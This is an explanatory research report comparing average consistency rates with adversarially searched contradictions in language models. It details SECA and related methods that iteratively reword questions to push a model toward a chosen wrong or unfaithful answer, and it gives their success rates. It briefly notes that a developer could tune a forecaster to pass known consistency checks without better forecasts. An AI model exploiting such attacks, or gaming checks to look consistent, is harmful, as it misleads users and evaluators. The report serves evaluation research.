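# Typical and worst-case inconsistency in language models: what fixed tests and automated searches each show

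## What do a consistency rate and a searched contradiction each measure?

A language model's answer to a question can change with the question's wording. Consistency testing means asking a model two or more related questions and comparing the answers. Some researchers fix the questions in advance and report how often the answers conflict. Others write a program that uses the model's replies to search for questions that produce conflicting answers. For the same model, the first method can give a figure of a few per cent and the second a much larger one. Both results bear on whether it makes sense to say that the model believes anything in particular.

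*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find the value of p in 24 = 2p, choosing from 4, 8, 12 and 24. The model picks 12 and explains that dividing both sides by 2 gives p = 12. When the question is reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", with the same options, the model picks 8. In its explanation, it correctly starts by dividing 24 by 2, but then keeps dividing until it reaches 8 and concludes that 8 doubled is 24. A program found the second wording by generating many versions of the question and keeping the ones that raised the model's probability of giving a particular wrong answer.

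In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to test directly whether a model "knows" a fact, and they use disagreement between its answers to equivalent wordings of a question as a practical signal instead. This assumes only that a belief is a stable state that shows in many answers. A pupil who believes that p is 12 will give that answer however the teacher phrases the question. If a model's answers change with the phrasing, either it has no such state or the state only weakly affects what it writes.

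Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this idea measurable. They suppose that for each case a model has one hidden number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and that every answer reflects this number with some noise. They asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each case, inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On this account, no single answer is the belief itself, and noise alone would produce an occasional stray answer.

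*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour. Philosophers have fuller accounts of belief, but this one is enough to start with. The paper also argues that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, so the algebra pair shows little by itself about what the model believes. The pair would matter much more if half of all wordings led the model to 8 than if one in ten thousand did.

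### The form of a consistency check

A consistency check is a rule about how a model's answers to two or more related questions must fit together, whatever the true answers are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Take questions x₁, x₂ and so on, and a relation P that people can verify among them. The rule says that if P holds among the questions, a relation Q must hold among the true answers. A model f is consistent under the rule if, for every set of questions,

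P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A violation is a set of answers that breaks the rule: P holds among the questions, and Q fails among the answers.

The simplest case is a rewording, which asks the same question in different words. Here P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "the answers are equal". For example, Fluri and his co-authors used two phrasings of a question about whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% by 2035. A forecaster should give both the same probability. For negation, P is "the second question asks about the opposite of the first" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to one". Entailment applies when one event cannot happen without another. Before the 2026 World Cup, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage to be consistent.

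Other rules have the same form. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists symmetry (swapping two texts should not change the model's judgement of them) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z). The survey also found that researchers have no agreed definition of consistency, and that some of the definitions in use contradict each other. A consistency figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which P and Q were used.

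A violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, because the rule guarantees that the true answers satisfy Q and the model's answers do not. This argument needs no answer key, which is why Fluri and colleagues proposed it for forecasts and other questions that nobody can yet mark. But it does not show which answer is wrong. If a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the first figure may be too high, or the second, or both. In the algebra example, we know that 8 is the mistake only because we can do the sum ourselves.

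Passing a check proves much less. A model that answered 8 to both wordings would be perfectly consistent.

The proof also depends on P holding. If a rewording changes the question, two different answers may both be right. An equivalence checker, which can be a person or a model, must therefore decide whether the rewording keeps the original meaning. Liang and colleagues, for instance, used a second language model, GPT-4.1-Mini, as the checker.

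Chance can also produce inconsistency, because many models pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Liang's team put the original wording of each question to Llama-3-3B, a small open model, up to 30 times. On 48.2% of the questions, it gave a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation at least once, although the team had kept only questions on which the model rated the correct option most likely. Researchers who compare one answer per wording could mistakenly attribute some of this variation to the wording. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by switching off the randomness in the model under test. Fluri's team asked identical forecasting questions four times and concluded that chance accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations they had found with rewordings.

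### Samples and searches

Testers can choose questions without looking at the tested model's answers, which gives them a sample. They can also run a search, a procedure that uses the model's answers, probabilities or internals to choose what to ask it next. A search's budget is the maximum number of questions it can put to the model.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of sampling. The researchers had a language model rewrite benchmark questions under neutral instructions, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a polite tone, and discarded versions that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. They chose the versions without regard to how the tested models would answer. The algebra example was a search, because the program consulted the model's probabilities at every step.

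An experiment on court cases shows how small a change can turn a random test into a search for contradictions. Fluri's team tested a classifier, built on an older kind of language model, that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether human rights were breached. When they reworded one fact picked at random, the decision flipped only where the original prediction was already close to 50%. When they instead reworded the fact to which the model's final attention layer gave the most weight, half the decisions flipped among the cases where the model had predicted no breach. Both tests used the same rewording tool and differed only in how the fact was chosen.

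Some studies count as a search when applied to one model and as a sample when applied to another. Yu's team trained a generator to reword questions, rewarding it whenever a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got the reworded question wrong, and then used it on eight models. For Qwen2.5-3B this counts as a search, because its own answers shaped the rewordings. GPT-5's answers did not influence them, so for GPT-5 the same rewordings are a sample, though from a generator trained to produce difficult ones.

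### Three rates

The average rate is how often violations occur when testers draw questions from a stated source without regard to how the model answers them. The worst-case rate is the share of original questions for which at least one admissible rewording or related question would produce a violation. For rewordings, let p be the share of a question's rewordings that produce a violation. The average rate is then the mean of p over all the questions, and the worst-case rate is the share of questions for which p is above zero.

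Researchers can estimate the average rate from a modest sample. They can rarely compute the worst-case rate, because a sentence has more rewordings than anyone could try. They can instead report a searched rate, which is the share of original questions for which a given search, with a given budget, finds a violation. Once researchers confirm that the violations are valid, the searched rate is a lower bound on the worst-case rate, because each question with a confirmed violation has p above zero and the search may have missed other such questions. A weak search may miss so many that its rate is below the average rate.

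Researchers use these names loosely. Yu's team report a "worst-case error rate", which is the share of questions on which the model fails for at least one of five generated rewordings. In this report's terms, that is a worst-of-k rate with k = 5, and the true worst-case rate is at least as high.

An average rate also depends on where the rewordings come from. Yu's team took the questions that the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B had answered correctly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and gave it one rewording of each. The model went wrong on 34.0% of them with rewordings from an untrained generator and on 55.1% with rewordings from the trained one. Part of that gap arises because the equivalence checker accepted 65% of the untrained generator's rewordings and 87% of the trained one's, and a rejected rewording counts as no failure. Dividing by those acceptance rates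 gives failure on roughly 53% and 63% of the accepted rewordings, which shrinks the gap from 21 points to about 10. This is approximate, because the acceptance rates cover the whole question set. The model still has two average rates, and neither is more "typical" unless we know which generator's rewordings better resemble the questions that users ask.

Yu's rates also depend on the starting set of questions, because they cover only those the model initially answered correctly. For Qwen2.5-3B, that was 246 of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA.

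All of these rates count violations but ignore their size. That is enough for multiple-choice answers, but probabilities can conflict by different amounts, so Fluri's team also measured the size of each violation. For negation, the size is the distance between the probability of an event and one minus the probability of its opposite, so the model that gave 70% and 50% has a violation of 0.2. For rewordings, it is the largest gap between the probabilities given for any two versions.

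A search can find inconsistencies at a lower rate than random sampling but find large ones at a higher rate, as the same team's work on chess shows. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. Among random positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 15.0% of cases. The team then ran a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds new positions from those with the largest rating changes, and the rate was 8.5 to 8.9% over three runs. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the rate was 0.05% for random sampling and 0.2 to 0.5% for the search, so which method finds more violations depends on the threshold.

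### A model with one hundred facts

An invented example shows how the average rate differs from the worst-case rate. Suppose testers ask a model about 100 facts and could try every rewording of each question. The answer never flips for 80 of the facts, flips on 5% of rewordings for another 15, and flips on half of rewordings for the last 5.

| Facts | Share of rewordings that flip the answer | Contribution to the average rate | Contribution to the worst-case rate |
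|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 15 | 5% | 0.75 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 100 | | 3.25% | 20% |

The average rate is (80 × 0 + 15 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.5) / 100, or 3.25%. The worst-case rate is 20%, since 20 facts have at least one rewording that flips the answer. Both figures are correct, so a researcher can fairly report that the same model gives the same answer almost 97% of the time or that a fifth of its answers will change under the right wording.

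If an automated search on this model finds a flip for all 5 of the shakiest facts and for 9 of the 15 that flip rarely, the searched rate is 14%. Someone who sees only that figure can conclude that the worst-case rate is at least 14%.

A claim about belief should treat the two groups of unstable facts differently. For the group of 15, the model gives its usual answer on 19 out of 20 wordings, so it seems natural to say that it has beliefs about those facts, in the working sense of the word. For the group of 5, its answers are no more consistent than coin tosses. The worst-case rate counts both groups the same. The average rate weights them differently but combines them into one number, and more than three quarters of that number comes from the group of 5.

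Reporting both rates helps, but it does not fully show how flips are spread across facts. A second model might flip on 3.25% of rewordings for every one of the 100 facts. Its average rate would also be 3.25%, but its worst-case rate would be 100%. A third might never flip on 80 facts and flip on 16.25% of rewordings for each of the other 20. It would match the first model on both rates, 3.25% and 20%, but have no coin-toss facts. To tell the first and third models apart, a tester would have to try many rewordings of each fact and count the flips.

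## How inconsistent are models on questions fixed in advance?

To measure an average rate of inconsistency, researchers need many related questions. They have taken these from human experts, language models, databases of facts and forecasting websites. Published rates range from a few per cent to well over half, and much of that spread comes from the choice of questions and the method of scoring.

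### Where the questions come from

The most careful method is to write the questions by hand. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) did this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, which tested BERT and similar early language models that fill in a missing word. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 sentence templates that express 38 relations in different ways. For example, a model should complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same television channel. The team took some templates from earlier datasets, found others by searching Wikipedia, and added their own, and two further experts corrected the list. When graduate students judged a sample of the templates, they agreed 95.5% of the time that the wordings matched. The consistency test used only the 31 relations that allow one right answer per subject. It excluded relations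 such as sharing a border, because a country can have several neighbours and two different answers may both be true.

Rewording large sets of exam questions by hand is too slow. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from six benchmarks covering science, reading comprehension, common sense and academic subjects. The team kept the answer options and their order unchanged, and gave all the versions to 34 models.

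Another source of test questions is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation. *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) presents KonTest, a program that turns such a graph into sets of equivalent questions and automatically checks the answers. In tests of Falcon, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, 1,917 of 9,979 inputs (19.2%) produced an error. The team also tried GPT-3.5 as a source of facts, but it was only 60 to 68% effective at constructing the knowledge the tests need.

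Forecasting questions take more work because the questions in a set must be logically linked. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting checks of Fluri's team to ten rules. GPT-4o built the sets from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 that a model had generated from news articles. Given questions P and Q, it might write "P and Q" and "P or Q". The probabilities of these two combinations must have the same sum as the probabilities of P and Q. Another rule requires the probability of P, times the probability of Q if P happens, to equal the probability of both.

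Pairing questions at random produces absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. The team therefore had a model score 2,000 candidate pairings for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. They then used another model call to remove sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. This left 500 sets per check for most of the models tested. The team asked each question in a set separately.

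Software wrote all the test questions except the hand-written set, and some of the models that wrote questions were also tested. GPT-4o mini is one of the 34 models that Lunardi's team tested, and GPT-4o is one of Paleka's forecasters. The results are still average rates, because the tested models' answers did not affect which questions were used. For instance, GPT-4o mini wrote its rewordings without seeing whether earlier ones had changed any model's answer, and Lunardi's team did not select the ones that had.

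### How scoring changes the figure

Suppose testers ask ten questions in six wordings each, the original and five rewordings. On eight questions the model always gives the same answer. On the other two, one of the rewordings gets a different answer from the rest. Three reasonable ways of scoring give three different rates:

| What the testers count | Calculation | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings whose answer differs from the original's | 2 of 50 | 4% |
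| Pairs of wordings whose answers differ | 10 of 150 | 6.7% |
| Questions with any difference among the six answers | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Six wordings form 15 pairs. On each of the two questions, one answer differs from the other five, which gives five conflicting pairs. The last row is a worst-of-k rate with k = 5. Adding rewordings can raise this rate but cannot lower it, so two such rates are comparable only if k is the same.

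Elazar and colleagues scored BERT-large on ParaRel in two ways. The model gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs of templates, and it answered correctly on every template for 29.5% of facts. With one standard template per relation, it was right 48.1% of the time, so roughly two-fifths of the facts it got right with the standard template were answered wrongly with at least one other. A dummy program that always names the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time.

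The gap between the two methods also appears in newer models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and four other models on 350 families of logic questions. Each family has a base question and reformulations of it, such as versions with a double negation or in the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its reformulation correctly in 72 to 100% of families, depending on the type of reformulation. Its overall score was 60.3%, lower than its score on any single type, as happens when a family counts only if the model answers all its reformulations correctly. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 92 to 100% on the separate types and 86.6% overall.

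Comparing average accuracy before and after rewording hides most of the inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy usually moved by less than five points, because answers that became right largely offset those that became wrong. For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, they compared the result on the original wording of each TruthfulQA question with the most common result across all its wordings. Overall accuracy was identical, but the result differed on 23% of the questions.

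Two probability forecasts are rarely exactly consistent, so testers must decide how large an inconsistency counts. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as prices and base their measure on arbitrage, a guaranteed profit from prices that contradict each other. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if it happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

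Negation shows how this works. Let a be the model's probability for an event and b its probability for the opposite. The trader moves these prices to p′ and 1 − p′, which are consistent. The total profit is then

2 log p′ − log[a(1 − b)] if the event happens, and

2 log(1 − p′) − log[(1 − a)b] if it does not.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal. Solving for p′ gives the size of the violation, V:

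V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If the model gives 50% to the event and 60% to its opposite, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55%, and V is about 0.01. The team chose this value as its threshold and counts any set at or above it as a violation. A model that gives 50% and 51% has a V of about 0.0001 and passes. The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their V is about 0.057. This suits forecasting, where confusing 1% with 11% is usually worse than confusing 50% with 60%.

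On this measure, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, was inconsistent more than half the time on several checks. On the questions from forecasting sites, it broke the negation rule in 58% of sets and the rewording rule in 56%. It broke the entailment rule in 27%, but that rule is easier to satisfy because it only requires one probability to be no higher than another. These rates are not comparable with those from multiple-choice tests. A model that moves from 50% to 60% when the question is reworded breaks the rewording rule here, but might have picked the same option both times in a multiple-choice test.

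Models with smaller violations also tended to forecast better. The team compared the average violation with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Across the forecasters they tested, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Correlations for individual checks varied widely. The conditional-probability rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, while negation had 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. The team also built a forecaster that uses arbitrage to correct its own answers. It became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A developer who knows which checks a test contains could therefore raise a model's consistency score without improving its forecasts.

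### Results for recent models

Lunardi and colleagues found that, on average across 34 models, 15 to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the six wordings, depending on the benchmark. This is again a worst-of-five rate. The average includes some very weak models whose accuracy is close to 24% on every benchmark. A model that always chose the same option would score about the same and look perfectly consistent. Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters, but positively correlated (0.79) among larger ones.

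Most models also scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. If so, a drop in accuracy may show that a model had memorized the original wording rather than that it misunderstood the new one.

The wording of the answer options also matters. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which the model doesn't write an answer, and the option to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. To separate knowledge from wording, the researchers trained one small model on English text and another on the same text machine-translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models scored 72.3% and 70.0%.

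The team's method, ParaEval, gives every option up to six wordings and scores it by the wording to which the model assigns the highest probability. This changed the two scores to 70.4% and 70.3%. Rewording only the correct option raised the English model's accuracy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. The effect also appeared in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. ParaEval measures whether a model can identify a fact in at least one wording, so it can give full credit to a model that fails on most wordings. A worst-of-k rate instead penalises a model for a single failure.

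Opinions are harder to test than facts, because there may be no correct answer. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used a model to extract about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. For example, one prompt asks the tested model to explain why sweatshops harm workers, and the other asks why they are a necessary part of economic development. A second model judges whether the two replies express the same view. Scores run from 0, for a complete reversal on every issue, to 100. Three Claude models scored between 66 and 69, while GPT-5 scored 26.

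Refusals explain part of this difference. A pair counts as fully consistent if the model refuses both prompts, and as half consistent if it refuses one. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused 30% of prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 7% and scored almost the same. The judge gave 82 to a set of deliberately consistent replies that human annotators rated at 99, so the Claude scores are closer to the practical maximum than they look.

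A low score on VAL-Bench is weak evidence that a model holds contradictory beliefs. Many of the prompts ask for the case for one side, and a model that supplies both cases may be doing what the user asked. The consistency check is valid only if each reply expresses the model's own view, and the prompts do not establish that.

On factual questions, the latest models are fairly consistent on average. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions from finance exams and financial reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, including rewording it, reordering the options, translating it and adding irrelevant text. For each kind of variation, they compared the answers to the original and three variants, using a score that is 1 when all the answers agree. The score was at least 0.8 in 89.7% of cases.

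These models were also often consistent when they were wrong. In the team's data, 60% of all wrong answers fell in the high-consistency group. Consistency still predicted accuracy, since about 6% of the answers in that group were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Giving the same wrong answer to every variation doesn't count against the claim that a model has beliefs, because we would expect the same from a model with a false belief.

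In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models answered 77 questions from an official law-school admission test five times each, and gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97% of them. Randomness alone could therefore account for an inconsistency rate of a few per cent on reworded questions.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) separates the effects of randomness and wording, using 15 questions about bird flu from public online discussions. Each question appeared in five reformulations, and both models answered every prompt 30 times. Their answers were highly consistent in meaning. On 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5 scored higher for agreement across reformulations than across repeats of the same prompt, so there was no sign that rewording added to the variation already present between repeats.

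### What an average rate depends on

A test can be easier when a language model rewords the questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how far accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell under the most damaging version of each of several kinds of change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points when GPT-4o reworded the questions, but 6.5 points under word-level changes such as typing errors and altered spacing. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 points. The team suggests that a language model may tidy up a question as it rewords it, or produce the kind of text that other models handle best. If so, tests built from model-written rewordings understate how often answers change when people write the questions. Because these figures measure net falls in accuracy, they also miss changes that cancel out, as when one answer becomes wrong and another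 becomes right.

Consistency can depend even more on the topic than on the writer. On ParaRel, BERT-large was consistent on 92% of pairs about capital cities and 44% of pairs about company ownership. It was also more consistent on facts it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). Faghih and colleagues found a similar spread in GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. It gave conflicting results, such as one correct and one incorrect answer, on 30% of question sets from SimpleQA, which asks for short and often obscure facts, and on 8% of those from competition mathematics. In VAL-Bench, models were more consistent on prominent controversies than on obscure ones. A benchmark's average therefore depends on its mix of topics.

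Few of these tests take their wording from people who use the models. ParaRel uses fill-in-the-blank statements, VAL-Bench asks for one-sided explanations, and exam questions include answer options that a user would rarely supply. Paleka's team made their sets more natural by removing odd pairings of events, but a model still wrote the linked questions. The bird-flu study started from questions that people had asked, but 15 questions on one subject are too few to give a general rate. To estimate how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use, researchers would need to sample real questions and the different ways people ask them.

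## How does a search find rewordings that change a model's answer?

A search chooses each question based on how the model answered earlier ones, so it can find wordings that a modest sample would probably miss.

### The problem a search tries to solve

Liang and colleagues state the task as constrained optimisation: the search makes one quantity as large as it can while obeying fixed conditions. Let x₀ be the original question, x a rewording of it, and y* a wrong answer chosen in advance. The search looks for the x that

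maximises log P(y* | x)

subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ N.

P(y* | x) is the probability that the tested model answers y* when asked x. E is 1 if the equivalence checker classifies x as having the same meaning as x₀, and 0 otherwise. N is the set of questions that read naturally. The logarithm does not change which x is best, but it makes very small probabilities easier to compare.

Without the two conditions, the task would be trivial. Adding "Respond falsely:" before a question makes a wrong answer more likely, but a model that gives one is only following an instruction. Changing 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p also makes the answer 8 more likely, because 8 is then correct.

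The formulation comes from image recognition, where researchers alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but a model gives it a different label. They can measure the size of the change in pixel values, but text has no equally good measure. The question about 24 = 3p differs from the original by one character and has a different answer, while "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" shares few words with the original and means the same thing. Liang's team therefore replaced closeness with a yes-or-no test of equivalence.

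Even a perfect solution to this problem would not give the exact worst-case rate. The formula includes only one wrong answer, y*, so a search can miss a rewording that leads to a different wrong answer. Raising the probability of y* also may not change the model's answer. If y* rises from 1% to 30% and the correct option has the other 70%, a model that picks its most likely option still answers correctly. Researchers therefore test the model on the final wording and count how often it fails.

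### Why testers have to ask the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the search for such rewordings before today's chatbots existed. They tested models that answered questions about a paragraph or an image, or judged whether a film review was positive. Their program used machine translation into other languages to reword a sentence, and tried the versions on the model until its prediction changed. It used the model's answers to decide when to stop, but not to guide its rewording, so this step was close to repeated sampling.

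The team then looked for simple rewording rules that each changed many answers. Shortening "What is" to "What's" turned 1% of the paragraph model's correct answers into wrong ones, and doubling the question mark did so for 3%. The model answered 1,230 km to "How long is the Rhine?" but "more than 1,050,000" when the question had a second question mark.

Crowd workers did about as well as the program at this task. They had ten attempts at each question and could see immediately whether the prediction had changed. For questions about images, they found a valid rewording that changed the answer in 34% of trials, compared with 36% for the program. The figure rose to 45% when workers instead chose from the program's five best suggestions, which combined the program's strength in finding candidates with people's better judgment of which ones kept the meaning.

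Retraining cut the image model's error rate on questions changed by four accepted rules from 12.6% to 1.4%. This result covers only those four rules, so other rewordings might still have changed the model's answers.

Testers could skip the search if they could recognise a bad wording by reading it. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to identify bad wordings this way in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each of a varied set of user requests, and people corrected them. Seven models then replied to each original request and its ten rewordings. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better.

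For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, this win rate averaged 29.2% over all wordings. It was 54.9% when the team counted only the best wording of each request and 9.4% when they counted only the worst, a gap of 45.5 points. The team used no search because they could try all eleven wordings. The gap grows with the number of wordings. It was 16.3 points with two and 33.6 with five.

This gap measures the quality of open-ended replies, so it is not a rate of contradiction. Part of it may be due to chance, because random variation would make the best of the eleven scores higher than the worst even if the wording made no difference.

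Nothing that Cao and colleagues tried could reliably pick out the worst wording in advance:

- Hardly any wording was the worst one for all seven models. Even among the three Llama models, the overlap was only 2%.
- Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, had no consistent relation to performance. Unusual wordings did better on some requests and worse on others.
- A small network trained on the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-chat was close to chance at telling which of two wordings would get the better reply.
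- When the team showed Llama-2-70B-chat its best and worst wordings and asked which would help it more, it chose correctly 59% of the time. The smaller Llama models and ChatGPT were at about 50%.

Random variation in the scores would make any such prediction harder. Still, a tester who wants to find the worst wording for a given model has little choice but to try wordings on that model, and a search avoids having to try them all.

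### One question through SECA

SECA, the method of Liang and colleagues, needs two helper models. GPT-4.1-Nano is the proposer, which writes rewordings, and GPT-4.1-Mini is the equivalence checker. The program first sets y* to the wrong option that the tested model considers most likely. It keeps three wordings at a time, and at the start all three are copies of the original question. Each round has four steps:

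1. The proposer writes three rewordings of each of the three current wordings. The program varies its instructions at random, asking for a "creative" rephrasing one time and a "nuanced" restatement the next, so that the results differ from each other.
2. The program reads off the tested model's probability of y* under each of the nine rewordings. It drops those that do not beat the best wording so far.
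3. The checker compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and rejects any that change its meaning.
4. The program pools the survivors with the three current wordings and keeps the three that give y* the highest probability.

One of the team's questions was "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" The table shows a first round of the search on this question. The first three wordings come from the team's record of the search, but the fourth wording and all the probabilities are invented.

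| Wording | Probability of y* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the wild progenitor of maize? (original) | 2% | Stays, in third place |
| Which wild species is the ancestor of maize? | 3% | Passes the check, second place |
| What is the wild ancestor identified as the original source of corn? | 5% | Passes the check, new best |
| Which wild plant did farmers replace with maize? | 11% | Checker rejects it |
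| Six other rewordings | 2% or less | Dropped before the check |

The next round starts from the wordings at 5%, 3% and 2%, and a new rewording goes to the checker only if its probability is above 5%. None of these wordings has changed the model's answer yet, so the program can measure its progress only from the probabilities.

Later wordings in the team's record include "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" This version no longer includes the word "wild", so a strict reader might not accept it as the same question. SECA limits such drift by always comparing a rewording with the original rather than the previous version. Otherwise, thirty small shifts in meaning could each pass the check and add up to a different question.

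The checker applies five conditions. The original question and the rewording must imply each other, and the rewording must add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer. In the team's comparison, human annotators were stricter than the checker. The search didn't check whether rewordings sounded natural, because the team assumed that a language model told to write a question would write a readable one. When they measured fluency afterwards, the rewordings found by the search were about as fluent as the originals.

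The search stops when y* passes a set threshold or after 30 rounds. With nine proposals per round, it can score up to 270 rewordings of one question, which takes about two minutes.

### How often SECA succeeds

Liang's team started with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept 347 questions from 16 subjects, all of which had a correct option that every tested model rated most likely. After each search, they gave the model the final wording up to 30 times with its usual randomness on. They counted the search as a success if at least one reply chose a wrong option with an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or unfaithful to the question.

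On subsets of 218 questions, the searched wording succeeded far more often than the original:

| Model | Original wording, 30 tries | Searched wording, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The figures for the original wording come from repetition alone. Both columns are based on up to 30 tries, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of what the new wording adds. That difference is 32 points for Llama-3-3B, 18 for Llama-3-8B and 27 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

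The comparison does not include rewordings that weren't selected for being damaging. Some of the 32 points might appear with any rewording by GPT-4.1-Nano, and the experiment cannot separate those from the points caused by choosing the most damaging one.

Thirty tries also hide how reliably a wording causes the error. The team published success rates for single tries as well, and averaging these over the 16 subjects shows two quite different patterns:

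| Model | Original, one try | Original, 30 tries | Searched, one try | Searched, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 47% | 23% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 34% |

For Llama-3-3B, a wording found by search usually makes an occasional error more frequent. It produces an error at least once on 81% of questions, but the error rate on any single try is only 23%. GPT-4's errors are much steadier. The corresponding rates are 34% and 29%, so a wording that causes an error at all does so on most tries. The GPT-4 figures come from only about 100 questions, but they are hard to attribute to chance. On roughly a quarter of those questions, the model seems to have one consistent answer to the original wording and a different one to the wording found by search.

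Raising the probability of y* is easier than changing the answer. On questions about clinical knowledge, the search increased GPT-4o-mini's log-probability for y* by 9.2 on average, a factor of about ten thousand, but changed the answer within 30 tries on only 46% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini initially gave the wrong options such low probabilities that even this increase was often too small to change the answer.

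Successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and use more varied vocabulary. The search generally did better in subjects that call for reasoning than in subjects that mostly test recall, such as law and philosophy.

### Answers from a supplied document

Many applications ask a model to answer questions from a document it is given. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) kept the document fixed and searched for rewordings of the question that led to an answer the document did not support. They used 100 examples from each of three datasets and tested five open and five closed models. They switched off randomness in the models so that random variation across repeated tries could not inflate the results.

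In one case, GPT-5-nano had to list a bank holding company's subsidiaries from its annual report, and it named five. When the search rephrased the request to ask what the subsidiaries were according to the same report, the model named only three.

Not all of the closed models provide their probabilities, so the team adapted SECA to work from text alone. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer against five criteria, such as whether it invents details or contradicts the document. The search keeps the rewordings whose answers the judge rates least faithful. A separate equivalence test requires the original and reworded questions to imply each other.

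For GPT-5-mini, this search had its largest effect on FaithEval:

| Dataset | Faithful answers, original wording | Faithful answers, searched wording | Searched rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA (financial filings) | 94% | 72% | 25% |
| ANAH-v2 (general topics) | 100% | 76% | 24% |
| FaithEval (deliberately false documents) | 72% | 22% | 70% |

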